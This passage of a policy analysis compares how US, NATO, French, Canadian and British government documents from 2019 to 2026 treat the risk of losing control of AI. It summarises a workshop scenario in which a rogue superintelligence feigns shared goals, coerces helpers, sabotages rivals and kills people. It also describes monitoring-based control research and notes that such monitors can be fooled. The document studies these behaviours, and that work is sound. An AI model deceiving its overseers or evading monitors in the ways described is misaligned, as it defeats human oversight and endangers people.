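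These are good recommendations, and several would also help against loss of control. Interpretability research might show that a system is pursuing the wrong goal before the system acts on that goal, and continuous monitoring might catch the first signs of loss of control. Both go beyond the Pentagon's principle of governability.

The commission was concerned with system failures and attacks by adversaries. In a footnote it warned that monitoring must itself be protected, because it could give spies and saboteurs a new way in. It didn't consider that the monitored system might try to evade the monitor. It wanted systems to "perform as intended" and relied mainly on testing to check whether they did. Testing works badly for a system that can recognise a test, a problem the Pentagon's weapons trials share, and by the commission's own principle people shouldn't depend on such a system.

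### "Decades away"

A short panel called "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, gives the commission's view of AI that could match people in all areas. On the commission's website, the panel shows one sentence until the reader clicks for the rest.

The January draft contains the full panel. The commissioners explained that existing AI had narrow skills, whereas people learn without explicit instruction, carry skills from one task to another and reason with common sense. They noted that some researchers used the term AGI for the goal of closing this gap. They wrote that success would have an "enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". They concluded that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the United States "should not shy away" from working towards systems with more human-like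 capabilities.

In the draft panel, the commission recommended trying to build AGI and didn't mention any risk in doing so. The 2016 Obama council also thought AGI was decades off, but it described the fear that people might lose control of it.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the section. Two pages earlier, the commissioners wrote that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult", and gave the example of new systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's, which few experts would have predicted five years before. If the speed of progress had just surprised experts so badly, the commissioners had reason to be less sure of distant dates.

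The commission was more careful in its final report of March 2021, which said that advances in AI could lead to sudden leaps in capability, that these might bring new risks, and that the country would need new policies and technical work to keep systems "aligned with goals and values, including safety, robustness, and trustworthiness". It also said the United States should ensure that AI systems match "our goals and values". This is the language of AI safety research, where an aligned system is one whose goals fit those of the people responsible for it. Calling for work on alignment implies that a machine could end up with the wrong goals even if its owner has good ones.

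That is about as close as the commission came to discussing loss of control. It didn't explain what would happen if alignment failed, and it gave no agency a task or deadline on alignment, although its 756-page report contains hundreds of specific assignments on other subjects. On the four-level scale, this is a mention in passing of a related problem.

The commissioners must have known of the argument. Matheny had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, and Horvitz had convened a panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009 to discuss the long-term future of AI, including fears that people would lose control of it. It seems likely that the fifteen commissioners, who needed a consensus, thought the subject too speculative or too far from what Congress had asked for.

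### What three safety organisations asked for

In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence told the commission that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI (*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, 2020). All three organisations work on risks from advanced AI.

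Some critics objected to a line in the commission's 2019 interim report, which said that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction". They argued that the Pentagon should speed up its safety reviews only in rare and specific circumstances. They also warned of arms races, accidents and "flash wars" that automated systems start in moments, and listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" among the possible causes of failure in power grids and nuclear command systems.

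They made sixteen recommendations. The final report met most of them at least partly:

| Request, September 2020 | Final report, March 2021 |
|---|---|
| Staff on the National Security Council to coordinate AI policy | Yes, and more: a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House |
| An executive order on autonomous weapons, and a State Department study of international limits, including a ban | No: the commission endorsed existing policy and rejected a ban |
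| More money for AI research on pandemics and climate change | Partly: large sums for AI research in general |
| Pentagon incentives that put safety above speed | Partly: senior officials for responsible AI, and ways for staff to raise concerns |
| Emergency channels and protocols for stopping escalation, and human oversight of nuclear weapons | Mostly: talks with Russia and China, "tripwires" and a nuclear pledge |
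| A specific, documented use for each system before development | Weakly: experts should "explore the possibility" of labels that state a system's task |
| Safety standards in Pentagon procurement | Mostly: NIST would supply standards, and the new officials would shape procurement |
| Safety talks with allies and rivals | Yes |
| Support for unofficial international forums | Not in chapter 4, which cites unofficial talks with Chinese experts as a hopeful sign |
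| Advice on AI safety for countries that receive US aid | Partly, with another aim: to offer them an alternative to Chinese technology |
| Updates to AI rules at least twice a year | No: the commission pointed to the existing annual review of Directive 3000.09 |
| An expert body to brief the government on AI ethics twice a year | Mostly: a standing body that gives advice "as needed" |
| More weight for AI in official forecasts, and "particular attention" to AGI | Barely: a short panel on AGI |
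| Funding for research on AI safety and ethics | Mostly: research on robustness, security and interpretability |
| Safety and ethics training for national security staff | Yes |
| Tests that account for rare catastrophes, with outside review | Partly: stress tests, and a review mechanism for high-risk systems |

The commission and the three organisations agreed easily on offices, training and research, which cost money but don't slow anyone down. To its credit, the commission also accepted the case for talking to rivals. It resisted requests to restrict particular weapons. It also gave little space to AGI, which the three organisations thought might arrive in "coming years or decades" and carried "tremendous risk and uncertainty". They had asked only that intelligence analysts include AGI in their forecasts.

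### Did the report feed an arms race?

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC in March 2021 that the report could lead to a proliferation of AI weapons that decide whom to kill. A broader criticism is that when a commission led by a former head of Google says America "must win", the Chinese government also hears it, and each country's fear of falling behind gives the other a reason to move faster.

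The commission described half of this mechanism when it wrote that the importance of AI in battle could push states to field untested systems, and it worried that Russia and China would do so. It gave little thought to whether a very public American campaign to be AI-ready by 2025 would add to the pressure on them, or on the Pentagon. The year before, the three safety organisations had raised the related problem that a government can count an enemy's missiles but can't easily judge the quality of the enemy's AI, so it is tempted to assume the worst.

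Work came closest to replying directly. In remarks that the consulting firm WestExec reproduced, he said the report "is not primarily about national defense, or even national security in the traditional sense" and that the competition was at its core about values. This answers the complaint that the commission was too militaristic, but it does little to address the arms race. Governments can compromise over money or territory more easily than with a rival whose victory would mean the spread of tyranny, so a contest of values may well be harder to slow down.

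The commissioners could have drawn better replies from the report itself. They opposed cutting all ties, and Klein, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, quoted their view that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". They also proposed regular high-level talks with China about new technologies. VentureBeat reported that these talks could be used to find areas of cooperation such as climate change. The commissioners also thought American restraint wouldn't make Russia or China more careful.

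The argument depends on that last claim. If China's pace depends only on its own ambitions, then American caution gives up the United States' lead without making anyone safer. If each country reacts to the other, caution by one might allow the other to be cautious too.

The commission's own version of events supports the second view. In its draft introduction, the commission wrote that a computer's victory over a human champion at the board game Go had "shocked other nations into action". Google DeepMind, a Western company, built that computer, and China published its national AI plan the year after the match. By the commission's account, then, a Western advance had helped to set off the Chinese effort that it wanted the United States to outrun. This suggests that the commissioners should have counted China's reaction as a drawback of their plan. It doesn't prove that American restraint would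 slow China, since it may be much easier to start a race than to stop one.

### Schmidt's later view

In March 2025 Schmidt, the commission's former chair, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper's account of the danger is very different from the commission's. The three wrote as private citizens, so the paper did not commit any government to a policy.

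The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats loss of control as a separate national security threat, alongside rival states and terrorists. Societies could gradually hand over too many decisions to AI, someone could deliberately release an AI agent that nobody can recall, or a developer could set off an intelligence explosion by letting AI systems do AI research without people. The commission had left out this last possibility, although the Obama White House had described it in 2016.

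Schmidt and his co-authors then connect loss of control to the rivalry between states. A country that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate every other country, while one that loses control endangers everyone, including countries that had no part in the project. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and the means to do so, from spying and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Schmidt and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. They conclude that a government crash programme to build superintelligence first would be dangerous because it would invite sabotage.

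Superintelligence Strategy, the 2025 paper Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, still supports competition. Much as the commission did, it calls for the United States to make its own advanced chips and use AI widely in its armed forces. It also calls for keeping dangerous AI and the chips behind it away from terrorists. But it takes a different view of the kind of lead a country can safely seek. In 2021 Schmidt and Work wrote that America had to win the AI competition with China. By 2025 Schmidt thought that trying to win outright might provoke an attack, and that a winner might not control what it had built.

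The obvious explanation for the change is that AI had improved much faster than the commission expected, so a danger that seemed decades away in January 2021 no longer seemed so distant. Schmidt's partnership with Hendrycks, who has worked on these risks for years, probably mattered too.

The new strategy also has serious problems. Mutual assured destruction works because a missile launch is hard to miss and its consequences are certain. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to detect because it happens inside computers, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not require a new building that a satellite could photograph. A rival may therefore strike too late, or strike a harmless project by mistake. The country whose data centre was attacked may not accept that the strike was a measured act of deterrence, which could cause the kind of unintended escalation that the commission warned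 about in chapter 4.

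## 2019 to 2026: NATO and allied defence strategies

In December 2019, NATO leaders agreed a roadmap for seven new technologies, including AI, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology, according to the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*. Allied defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021), less than eight months after the NSCAI submitted its final report. Allied leaders endorsed a revised version in July 2024.

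The public versions of both strategies are official summaries. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance had not released the full text of the revision and that the summary contained few details. The allies may have privately discussed subjects that the summaries omit.

### NATO's six principles

In 2021 NATO defence ministers said AI offered a chance to "strengthen our technological edge" but would also speed up the threats the allies face. They set four aims: to lead by example in the responsible use of AI, to adopt it faster, to protect the allies' own AI, and to guard against malicious use by states and other groups. They also committed NATO and its members to six principles for every type of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

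Five of NATO's six principles closely match the Pentagon's principles of 2020. The sixth is lawfulness, under which the allies develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. NATO's version of governability is broader than the Pentagon's in one respect and weaker in another. The Pentagon's principle covers only "deployed" systems, whereas NATO's applies at the various stages of a system's life, so an ally should also be able to stop a system that behaves in unintended ways during development. But the Pentagon requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, and NATO gives these only as examples of steps an ally might take. An ally could therefore argue that it meets the principle if it can correct a drone's unintended behaviour with a software update.

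Apart from governability, the ministers' main concern about control was that an adversary might capture the allies' AI. They expected some states and other groups to exploit flaws in these systems, and called for protection against "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". They suggested security certification and audits that "stress-test" systems. They also warned that adversaries might use disinformation to make the public distrust military AI, and promised to counter such efforts. This is a real danger, but some distrust of military AI is reasonable, and the ministers did not explain how they would distinguish it from distrust caused by disinformation.

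In October 2022 the ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Its members come from government, universities, companies and civil society. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board started work on a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI.

### What the 2024 revision added

ChatGPT became popular between the two strategies, and the allies revised their strategy largely because of generative AI, which produces text, code, images and audio. They wrote that it was "vital" for NATO to use these technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". They kept the four aims and six principles almost unchanged but increased the intended outcomes from six to nine. The outcomes include a network of test centres across the alliance, a workforce that knows how to use AI, closer monitoring of AI trends and "measurable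 steps" to build AI into allied forces through NATO's regular defence planning.

The allies also distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from frontier models, which are "multi-purpose and capable of performing complex tasks". They noted that the risks differ but did not explain how in the public summary.

This distinction poses a problem for the reliability principle, which requires testing within well-defined uses. Such testing works for software that finds tanks in satellite images. But if an army uses a frontier model to summarise reports, testing the summaries reveals little about the abilities that matter most for loss of control, such as writing code or operating other software.

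The most detailed passage on danger is about disinformation, which the allies feared could affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise its soldiers. Their only comment on the dangers of the new models themselves was that safety concerns "are significant, particularly for military use", and their proposed remedy was to influence international norms. Both points come under a heading about adversaries, so it is unclear whether the allies meant AI that fails, AI that an enemy uses or AI that nobody controls.

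NATO's two summaries clearly cover only operator control and capture by an adversary. On supplier control, the allies acknowledged that private companies lead AI development but did not discuss what to do if a company withdraws or alters a product. They also left out unintended escalation, which is surprising for an alliance that exists partly to deter a nuclear power. This had been the NSCAI's main worry in its chapter on autonomous weapons.

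NATO's public documents do not discuss loss of control in the strict sense. NATO works by consensus among about thirty governments, so these documents probably contain only what no member objects to. The allies did recommend "alternative scenario planning" as a form of foresight, which would be a natural way to examine loss of control.

The allies have not revised the strategy again. On 30 November 2026, NATO's innovation page still described the 2021 and 2024 strategies as the current ones, although the allies had approved a communications strategy and a quantum roadmap that year. The page lists faster adoption first among the alliance's aims for AI and responsible use second, the reverse of the order in both strategies. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, but it fits the allies' other decisions. In June 2025 their leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into the armed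 forces within 24 months. The plan is partly meant to help members "commit resources and accept risk", which probably refers mainly to the risk of buying something that doesn't work.

### France: who owns the technology

French officials have approached AI largely as a question of independence. In July 2025 the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, updated France's main security strategy, the *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025). Russia dominates the document, in which the French think tank IRIS (2025) counted 50 uses of "Russia" and 29 of "Russian". The strategy warns of a particularly high risk of a major war in Europe by 2030, accompanied by sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation in France. It cites the European Union's defence white paper of March 2025 as a sign that Europeans are taking more responsibility for defending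 the continent.

The officials said AI was transforming targeting and strikes. They thought it could narrow the gap between strong and weak powers and quickly spread dangerous abilities, because both states and other groups can use it. They mentioned cyberattacks and wanted France to watch for new biological and chemical threats that AI makes easier to develop. All of these dangers come from the people using AI.

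The French review gave much more attention than NATO did to dependence on suppliers. It named American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as examples of concentrated power in advanced technology, and warned that the dominance of the big platforms makes customers dependent on their products. It proposed that France master AI itself, sometimes with trusted partners, and build its own data centres and computing capacity. Each ministry concerned had six months to draw up a roadmap for carrying out the review.

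This order has a deadline, but it is about sovereignty. The French verb it relies on, *maîtriser*, can mean to master a subject or to keep something under control. In the chapter on technology, it means having the engineers, factories and know-how. A country could have all of these and still build a system that nobody controls. The other sense appears in a passage on attack satellites and military activity in space, where the English translation (SGDSN, 2025) has "uncontrolled escalation". The document does not link that danger to AI.

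French sovereignty over AI could affect the risk of loss of control in two ways. Officials could shut down a system running on French machines without a foreign company's agreement. But if France achieved its aim of becoming a leader in AI, one more country would have to agree before anyone could slow the most dangerous research.

The French armed forces describe AI in equally practical terms. Marine nationale's *Stratégie d'intelligence artificielle pour la guerre navale* (2025) sets the navy's goal as gaining and keeping an information advantage, from recruitment to combat. At a hearing in March 2025, the chair of the National Assembly's defence committee called AI fundamentally dual-use and described a strategy of bringing civilian innovations into the forces, according to Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025). Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026) shows that he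 still used the 2025 review as his reference in May 2026.

### Canada: keeping up with allies

Canada's defence AI strategy commits the armed forces to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. In the foreword, the defence department's top civil servant and top general argued that allies were adopting AI so quickly that Canada could lose its "credibility and relevance as a fighting force" (Department of National Defence, 2024). They also feared losing their advantage over adversaries, and elsewhere the department mentioned China's plan to dominate AI by 2030, but the most immediate pressure was to keep up with allies.

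The department called AI "a powerful tool", and its main example is a modest one, software that predicts equipment failures on navy ships. Researchers trained it on three years of sensor data from engines, generators and other machinery. It predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time. It also raised false alarms, but sailors can check a doubtful warning by inspecting the engine.

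The guiding principle on control is that AI should "augment, not replace" human action and decisions. The department wanted people always to check AI's outputs against expert judgement. Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military* (2024) reported that the defence minister, Bill Blair, repeated at a summit in Seoul the promise that AI would not replace humans. This form of operator control is a sensible rule for maintenance software, but it gets harder to follow as systems start to work faster than people can check.

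The table compares these four documents.

| Document | Stated purpose | Main rival or threat | Terms used for control | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2021 | Adopt AI faster and use it responsibly | Unnamed states and groups that misuse AI or tamper with the allies' systems | "Governability"; "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" | Absent from the public summary |
| NATO, 2024 | The same, with generative AI in use "as soon as possible" | Unnamed adversaries and competitors; disinformation | The same principles; "adversarial interference" | Absent from the public summary, which has one general sentence on safety concerns |
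| Department of National Defence, 2024 | Make Canada's forces "AI-enabled" by 2030 | Falling behind allies, then adversaries | "Augment, not replace" | Set aside, because AGI is out of scope |
| SGDSN, 2025 | Prepare France for a possible major war by 2030 | Russia; dependence on foreign suppliers | *Maîtriser*; "sovereign" | Absent from the sections on technology and AI |

### The Ottawa workshop on superintelligence

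The Department of National Defence wrote that even the most advanced AI at the time was narrow, and that experts disagreed on "when or even if" anyone would develop AGI. It concluded that AGI systems were "therefore outside the scope of this Strategy".

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies, met in Ottawa to discuss those systems. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's report, published in 2026, lists six kinds of risk, including terrorist attacks, global tyranny and, last, an "existential threat due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence".

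The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop but did not commission the report. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the opinions were their own and not necessarily those of the participants or their organisations. They recorded no government commitment to adopt the scenarios. Canada had already published its defence strategy by then.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves by 2030, whether people can control it, and how many companies or countries are at the frontier. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. In most of the five, people largely keep control of AI systems, and the danger comes from misuse, overdependence, war or dictatorship. In the last, one or more artificial superintelligences (ASIs) escape control.

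In the scenario they described, a company that cuts corners on safety wins the race and builds a system whose goals conflict with people's. The system can't yet act alone in the physical world, so it pays, threatens or persuades people to help it. It pretends to share their goals, perhaps by inventing useful medicines, while sabotaging any AI that could compete with it. Once it can build its own robot factories, it no longer needs people, and it disempowers or kills them.

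On the four-level scale, this is a full description of loss of control, with non-binding recommendations to governments in general. Cass-Beggs and da Mota told security officials that AI is not only a tool for or against an enemy, and that "in the case of rogue ASI, the AI is the enemy."

The department and the two researchers started from much the same premise, that experts disagree about the future of AI. The department responded by leaving AGI out, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota argued that it would be "irresponsible" for governments not to plan for AGI or superintelligence, even if either had only a five percent chance of arriving within five years.

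The department's choice is defensible for a plan about what to buy, since nobody can write purchasing rules for a product that doesn't exist. But the plan runs to 2030, and a defence ministry also has to think about systems that others build. The plan's picture of AI was also out of date, listing among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot learn across problems". A few months later, Canada endorsed a NATO strategy that described frontier models as multi-purpose.

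The five percent argument is also incomplete. Governments can't prepare for every improbable disaster, so a small chance of an enormous harm is a good reason to act only if acting is likely to help and not too burdensome. Many of the recommendations meet these conditions. Reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping offline copies of important knowledge would be useful in almost any future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommended preventing everyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. That would be far more burdensome, so the probability of the harm matters a great deal, and governments would want better evidence about it than a workshop can provide.

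The workshop is also weak evidence about what Canadian officials believe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately chose extreme and neglected scenarios, which they adapted from a background paper that participants received in advance. By spending a day on the subject, security officials showed only that they were willing to consider it.

Some participants still thought mainly about who would own the AI. Some called a superintelligence under Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants were less afraid of an American one because the United States was an ally, and some thought the pragmatic course was to "hope to be on their good side". In both cases, they assumed that somebody could control a superintelligence, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota considered highly unlikely if it arrived soon.

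By contrast, participants discussing the uncontrolled system thought every country had a reason to avoid extinction, so the most important step was an international agreement to prevent such a system. NATO's governability principle relies on people being able to turn a system off, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought it would probably be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it could outthink humanity. Their emergency plan for catching one earlier includes isolating or destroying its data centre and, if necessary, shutting down the internet.

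Cass-Beggs and da Mota considered that plan a last resort and thought prevention far safer. Prevention depends mostly on the United States and China, where the leading companies are. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggested that if those two countries were unwilling to cooperate, others like Canada could lay the foundations of an agreement for them to join later.

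## 2021 to 2026: Britain names loss of control

Canada's defence ministry left AGI out of its strategy, and Canadian security officials discussed it only at a workshop. British ministers had put AGI into national policy in 2021. But for the next four years, technology and science officials wrote most of the British texts on loss of control, while officials responsible for defence and emergencies wrote mainly about enemies and criminals who use AI.

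### The 2021 strategy and the defence ministry's response

The UK's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" it would mean for Britain and the world. Eight months earlier, the NSCAI's draft report had recommended trying to build AGI but had not mentioned any risk.

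Most of the strategy is about growth, with sections on data, computing power, finance and trade. But ministers also set two tasks in response to their worry, both without deadlines. They told the Office for AI, a government policy unit, to coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. They also said central government would work with the national security apparatus to consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

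In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its own strategy, the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). In its foreword, the Defence Secretary dwelt on Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier that year. Quin (2022), the minister for defence procurement, told Parliament that AI would help modernise the armed forces and "secure our military edge".

The Ministry of Defence made many commitments in the strategy and its companion paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), including one to keep a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts, welcomed this as one of several commitments that reflected its own recommendations, and also called for an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence.

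The promise doesn't make clear which risks the ministry had in mind. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm would also be an existential risk, and one that a defence ministry has particular reason to worry about. On the four-level scale, the promise is a mention in passing, possibly of a risk other than loss of control. The ministry's priorities were much clearer. In February 2024, the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* called it "essential" for the armed forces to embrace AI and so keep their technological edge.

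### The October 2023 papers

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) was the main paper in a set published the week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Eight experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, who had warned publicly about loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about such warnings. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the paper pointed particularly to the dangers of misuse, harm to society, and loss of control.

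*UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, a forum post from the time, reproduces the passages that matter most here. The officials named two conditions for a catastrophe:

1. AI agents would have to become very capable, perhaps better than human experts in fields such as political strategy, weapons design or improving themselves.
2. The AI would have to "be given or gain" some control over systems with large effects on the world, such as military or financial ones.

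The officials wrote that experts disagreed about the first condition. Some thought such agents might arrive soon, and others doubted that anyone would ever build them. The officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", but they also wrote that many experts considered loss of control a real possibility, and possibly permanent.

The words "be given" in the second condition deserve more attention than they received. An AI that a defence ministry has installed in a weapons network does not have to overcome the network's defences, as an AI breaking in would. The Ministry of Defence was planning to use AI throughout the armed forces, so its choices were among those that could bring the second condition about. The systems it was considering in 2022 were much too limited to meet the first condition, but the ministry would need to reassess this if it replaced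 them with frontier models.

The paper's annexes differ sharply. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), government scientists concluded that they could not rule out an existential threat, although many experts thought it highly unlikely. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. It forecast that generative AI would make hostile people more capable and their attacks more effective, and that it was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.

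These two conclusions are compatible because Annex B covered only the following two years. Still, the annex that draws on intelligence assessments is the one that treats AI as a tool.

The government's frankest papers on this subject also tend to carry disclaimers. The main 2023 paper has a notice that it does not represent government policy, and Annex A has a similar one. So does the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), an updated set of possible futures for policymakers. The disclaimers probably help officials write candidly, but they also make it easy for other departments to ignore the papers.

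### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the European Union. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the central passage, which says substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories added that these risks were hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understood what the systems could do. They called understanding the risks "especially urgent".

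This is loss of control in roughly the sense that safety researchers use. The words "unintended" and "alignment with human intent" rule out capture by an adversary and control by a supplier. The signatories gave the problem as much prominence as misuse, but they didn't define it or require anyone to address it.

That restraint probably explains why rivals could sign. In Entman's terms, the declaration defines a problem, gives a cause and recommends more research, but it blames nobody. Chinese and American officials could both accept all of it without admitting fault.

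The summit had a separate roundtable on loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). In another session, participants pointed out that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it for anyone to download. They were worried mainly about misuse, but the point also applies to loss of control, because shutting down one copy does little when thousands of people have their own.

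Britain also signed the declaration from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, which reaffirmed the commitments to safety. It did not sign the February 2025 Paris summit's statement, which was mainly about inclusion and sustainability.

### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

The government launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test advanced models. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

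Loss of control stayed in the programme. The institute has two teams on the subject, as the House of Lords Library explains:

- The **control** team designs safeguards that should work even if an AI is trying to get round them. In one arrangement, a second AI monitors the first and flags anything suspicious, and a human then audits what it has flagged.
- The **alignment** team funds research on training AI to do what people intend. The hard part is finding methods that need little or no human oversight, because people won't be able to check everything that more capable systems do.

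The control team's approach fills a gap in the Pentagon's governability principle, under which someone has to notice that a system has gone wrong before they can switch it off. The British researchers assume that the system may hide what it is doing. Their method still depends on the monitor, which may miss things or be fooled by the system it watches.

The change of name did not narrow the institute's work to hackers and terrorists, though it could have, since "security" usually implies an attacker. The new name may even have helped, because it is easier to interest an intelligence agency in a security risk than in a topic grouped with algorithmic bias. But loss of control now competes for staff and attention with crimes that are already happening.

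### The security documents of 2025

In June 2025 three outside advisers, led by the former NATO secretary general George Robertson, completed the Strategic Defence Review for the government. They wanted the armed forces to move quickly towards autonomy and AI, and proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The government published its National Security Strategy later that month, and in a statement to the Commons a minister promised to "embed national security in our artificial intelligence agenda".

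The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers risks that build up over years. It says the National Security Strategy highlighted "serious and novel security risks" from AI. That phrase could include loss of control, but the analysis's four-page entry on frontier AI never names it. The entry covers biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images, cyberattacks, lost jobs and lost tax revenue, and it links AI to biological weapons.

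The closest the authors came to naming loss of control was a remark that rapid progress might outpace safety measures. They also feared that an AI arms race between countries would make it harder to agree on the "long term management on its misuse", so here too their concern was what people might do with AI. They listed the AI Security Institute first among the safeguards but did not mention its work on control.

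Three months later, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, did name the risk. In his annual threat update in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully to avoid scaremongering and was not predicting Hollywood scenarios. AI might never "mean" harm, he said, but it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm."

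McCallum's speech is significant because MI5 usually deals with spies and terrorists who mean harm, and he was telling his audience that a threat to national security can exist without an enemy. But he announced no measures, saying only that MI5, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the AI Security Institute were thinking about the risk.

The government had also paid RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for a loss of control incident. RAND published its findings in July 2025 and recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, which suggests that emergency planners did not yet have either.

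### Why loss of control was not in the emergency plans

The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to Britain. Emergency planners use it to prepare for events like floods and cyberattacks. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government whether the next edition would include loss of control.

The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not answer yes or no. He explained that officials review the register to keep "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness", and that the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk. But he disclosed that the technology ministry kept its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control.

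The Cabinet Office published a new edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July, with seven new risks. Its announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), lists five of them: interference in democracy, cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water and on police systems, and "digital resilience failure". Loss of control is not among the five. The announcement describes AI as helping criminals attack computer systems.

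Jarvis's reason is partly persuasive. A local emergency planner can stockpile sandbags for a flood but can't do much about an AI that has escaped from a laboratory, and if such an AI shut down hospitals, the response would be much like that to a cyberattack. But someone would also need the authority to order a data centre to close, perhaps within minutes and perhaps in another country, and plans for floods or cyberattacks don't cover that.

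Calling AI a chronic risk also fits only the passive kind of loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to machines. It fits badly with sudden cases, such as an AI agent escaping over a weekend.

A companion question, about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, went to the technology ministry. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his answer in March, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described research on whether AI could evade control, as well as the Alignment Project, a consortium that distributes up to £27 million for research. He did not identify any way of coordinating preparations across the government. He said ministers would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers had not published a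 bill by the start of 2026.

The Ministry of Defence was less cautious about the pace of AI. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which the UK government published in June, said that AI's capabilities were doubling every four months and had already surpassed "PhD-level intelligence". It treated these claims mainly as a reason to put AI at the centre of defence, though they would alarm someone worried about control.

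Some people with defence backgrounds disagree. RUSI, a defence think tank, published a commentary by a former Defence Secretary who once considered nuclear war the greatest danger to humanity. The former minister now thinks superintelligent AI is a threat of similar scale and wants governments to prohibit it.

The table compares the two groups of documents up to July 2026.

| Period | Technology and science | Defence and security |
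|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | *National AI Strategy*: takes "non-aligned" AGI seriously | *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and companion paper: AI as a military advantage, with one promise to consider extreme risks |
| 2023 | *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*: loss of control, with conditions and expert disagreement | Annex B: AI makes hostile people more capable |
| 2025 | AI Security Institute: research teams on control and alignment | *Chronic Risks Analysis*: misuse, bias, jobs and an arms race; MI5's threat update: AI that may evade control |
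| January to July 2026 | Technology ministry's AI risk register: loss of control scenarios | Defence letter: AI as a military advantage; risk register announcement: AI as a help to cyberattackers |

### Autumn 2026: the subject reaches the Prime Minister

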